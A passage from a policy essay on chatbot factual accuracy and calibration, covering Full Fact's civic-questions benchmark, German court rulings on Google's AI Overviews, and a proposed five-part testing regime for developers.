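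Staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics, such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers graded the replies by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, which includes representing the evidence correctly;
- transparency, which covers expressing uncertainty, citing good sources and separating fact from opinion;
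- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognizes that its information may be old;
- consistency over time and between different wordings;
- civic responsibility, meaning balance on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases they clearly failed to give consistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

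The missing caveats matter for interim measures because an answer can mislead even when each statement in it has a source. For example, a page about England can support a sentence about voter identification, but the answer can still mislead someone in Northern Ireland. A tester who measured only citation support would miss the problem.

The charity Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full, and the October report includes the questions and model answers. This lets anyone check the grading, but a developer could also correct only those 22 answers. Full Fact could prevent this by replacing questions regularly or keeping some private until it has graded the answers.

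The benchmark is too small to measure calibration. It collects about 1,540 answers per chatbot over ten weeks by asking the same 22 questions every day. Even if a chatbot got all 22 right, its error rate on similar questions could be as high as 13%, using the same 95% bound as for drug doses. A chatbot can earn a better transparency grade by expressing uncertainty, but 22 questions are too few to show whether it does so mainly when it is wrong.

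Asking the same questions every day does offer a way to test what Yona and colleagues call faithful uncertainty. If a chatbot gives one answer on Sunday and a different one on Monday, it should have hedged on both days. Full Fact could compare how much the chatbot hedged with how much its answers varied, without deciding which answer was right. It would have to exclude questions where the facts, the search results or the model had changed between days.

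Other organizations have shown that outsiders can do this work on a larger scale. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that in the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, journalists in 18 countries and 14 languages found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers they reviewed. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, has built CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of questions about public services. The institute's research director, Elena Simperl, called for investment in independent benchmarks and for openness about uncertainty. A government buying a chatbot for its website could require such a test before the purchase.

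*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a broader truthfulness standard under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should be able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. It called for institutions to evaluate systems before and after release, but warned that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship. Full Fact's grading of disputed civic topics carries some of that risk, which is a good reason to publish the questions and model answers. Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI and public reasoning for the research group Forethought, has argued for early work on norms for how AI systems produce and communicate knowledge.

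### What the Munich ruling adds

Courts can put pressure on developers without choosing a metric. On May 28, 2026, the regional court LG München I (2026) held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two Munich publishers had sued. When someone typed one publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then described the publisher as known for dubious practices and included advice on how to respond to them.

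The overview had mixed up the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the two groups, and the article listed as the main source didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained on February 2, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text. The court issued an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. LG München I decided that this protection didn't apply to the AI overview, because the overview was Google's own statement. Google's AI had organized and evaluated the material in its own words and added claims that weren't on any of the pages. The court also found that AI overviews, unlike search engines, aren't essential for using the internet.

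Two parts of the court's reasoning apply directly to interim measures. The judges found that Google could have checked the overview against the pages it relied on. A claim checker does this, and a good one would have caught the error, since no page supported the link between the companies. Google argued that users know they should check the sources. The court replied that the possibility of checking doesn't normally remove liability, that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable, and that overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

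A warning or a hedge would not have protected Google. One of the two overviews claimed only that there were "indications" of scams, and the injunction forbids that version too. Under the German rule the court applied, an injunction doesn't require fault, so a company can be liable even if its model was well calibrated and the false statement was one of the few errors expected of it.

A Berlin court reached a different result four days later, in a trademark case about AI overviews that listed cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, compares the two rulings. The Berlin judges found that Google hadn't used the trademarks for its own advertising, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. SKW Schwarz concludes that the legal risk grows as a text moves away from its sources. The two cases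 involve different areas of law, but together they give developers a reason to improve citation support.

However, liability is a poor way to achieve calibration, because an injunction penalizes false statements but not withholding correct answers. Google could comply by showing no overviews for searches about companies and scams, with no limit on how many correct answers users lose. Accuracy benchmarks have the opposite fault, since they penalize declining to answer as much as answering wrongly. The ruling also covers only false statements about the person or company suing, so a doctor who relied on a wrong dose of trientine would need a different legal claim.

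### Openings in law and diplomacy

The Munich decision may not last. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal in June. Google still argues that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026). But other German courts have taken a similar approach. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which rest on competition law or on the rights of people a chatbot had described falsely. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision could guide lower courts nationwide.

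The EU's AI Act offers less help for now. LG München I found that the act gave the publishers no claim against Google. Where the act already applies, people can complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to using any remedies under other laws. Campaigners could still use such complaints to ask authorities what evidence developers have about their assistants' errors.

The clearest diplomatic opening is the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the UK would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its planned subjects include independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Those terms could cover a published record of wrong answers or leave it out, so fact-checkers and researchers have a reason to propose specific wording before the negotiations.

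Published scientific evidence already supports including it. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The report also noted that people tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error. Negotiators are more likely to agree on publishing test results than on one maximum error rate for every use.

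### Would interim targets let developers stop there?

Developers can meet interim targets now, even though good calibration across all subjects is still out of reach. A campaign that demanded only full calibration would delay improvements that could already prevent harm.

A developer with a low hallucination rate might declare the problem solved. Journalists and regulators might then lose interest, even though users still couldn't tell whether a particular answer was 60% or 95% likely to be right. There is little direct evidence of this, but training experiments show how it could happen. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to abstain can get stuck at one rate of answering, so it can meet a target for wrong answers and still have no adjustable threshold for when to answer.

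Other interim measures help developers work toward calibration. A filter on finished answers needs a confidence score for each one, and better scores immediately reduce the number of correct answers it blocks. To show scores in a domain, a developer has to build the question sets and pay for the grading that calibration requires anyway. Citation support contributes less to calibration, though it can catch consistent errors. A campaign should favor measures that keep a score for every answer over those that only train a model not to answer.

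A demand that meets both concerns would have five parts:

1. The tester chooses new questions. For each one, the developer supplies the assistant's normal reply, its best guess if it declined, and a confidence score. Users don't have to see the guess or the score.
2. The tester publishes the number of right, wrong and declined answers, the full curve, and the share of right answers in each band of confidence, separately for each subject.
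3. The tester checks citations and flags on important claims that it selected before seeing the replies.
4. The tester puts some of the questions to the public product through ordinary accounts, in case the developer supplied a more careful version for the test.
5. The developer repeats the test with each major release. Once the score passes in a subject, the developer shows it to users there.

Users would benefit from the interim measures immediately, and the public could see whether calibration was improving. Suppose a company's assistant gave 20 wrong answers per 100 questions in one release and 7 in the next, but in both releases only 75% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right. The company could fairly advertise a more careful assistant, but readers of the results would know that its stated confidence was no more reliable than before.

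The passing standard should also rise over time. A standard based on Evans and colleagues' idea of negligence would rise this way because it depends on what current systems can recognize. If one developer's assistant reliably detects a type of error, a buyer can reasonably expect the same from the others. A fixed limit of 5 wrong answers per 100 questions would become too easy to meet as models learned more facts.

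Producing the extra data takes little work, since the developer needs only one more reply for each declined question and a score that many systems could already compute. Expert grading takes more work, so testers should begin with a few subjects where mistakes do serious harm. Developers may object to releasing withheld guesses. They would have good reason to object when the questions are about weapons or private individuals, but testers can leave those questions out.

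Large buyers could require the five parts before any law or treaty does. A health service that buys an assistant for thousands of doctors can put them in its contract, choose children's drug doses as the first subject, and have its own pharmacists grade the answers.
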